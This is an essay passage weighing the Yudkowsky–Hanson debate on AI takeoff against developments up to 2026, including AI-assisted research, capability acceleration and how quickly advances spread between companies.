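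Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a parable about gods who compete through the species they sponsor. The god of an obscure line of apes is about to win. The rise of humans is a better comparison for AI than the rise of the first replicator, because it happened much faster and because humans had living rivals that were also adapting.

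### The record of AI to December 2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first human-level AI directly, and Hanson expected engineers to copy it from a brain. Instead, developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and then train it further on tasks with feedback. This partly answers McAllister's objection that the analogy with the first replicator fails because Hanson already had a model of the coming change. Hanson's model was wrong about how AI would be built, but so was Yudkowsky's. The main question they disagreed about depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement and how quickly the gains reach competitors, not on how the AI is built.

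AI now does a real share of AI research. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described how AI was speeding up its work while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

How much such help speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Hanson made much the same point in 2008 when he said that improving one part improves the whole only a little. But if AI did 90% of the tasks, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky's case depends less on the share AI does now than on whether the last few per cent will be as easy to automate as the rest, which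 nobody knows.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures around the time that "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several changes happened within a few months of one another, including more computing when answering and heavier use of training by trial and error. People made those changes, so the faster trend does not by itself show that AI has begun to improve AI.

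On leakage, the public record favours Hanson. The leading companies stay close together, and the best downloadable models are Chinese and a matter of months behind. How reassuring that lag is depends on the speed of progress. If progress ran ten times as fast, a competitor six months behind would be missing what used to take five years. Leakage would have to speed up along with research to keep the gap from growing.

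Public models are also an incomplete guide, because a company could keep its best models private and use them to build better ones. Such a company would start to resemble Hanson's UberTool. But if several companies did this, secrecy alone would not put any of them ahead.
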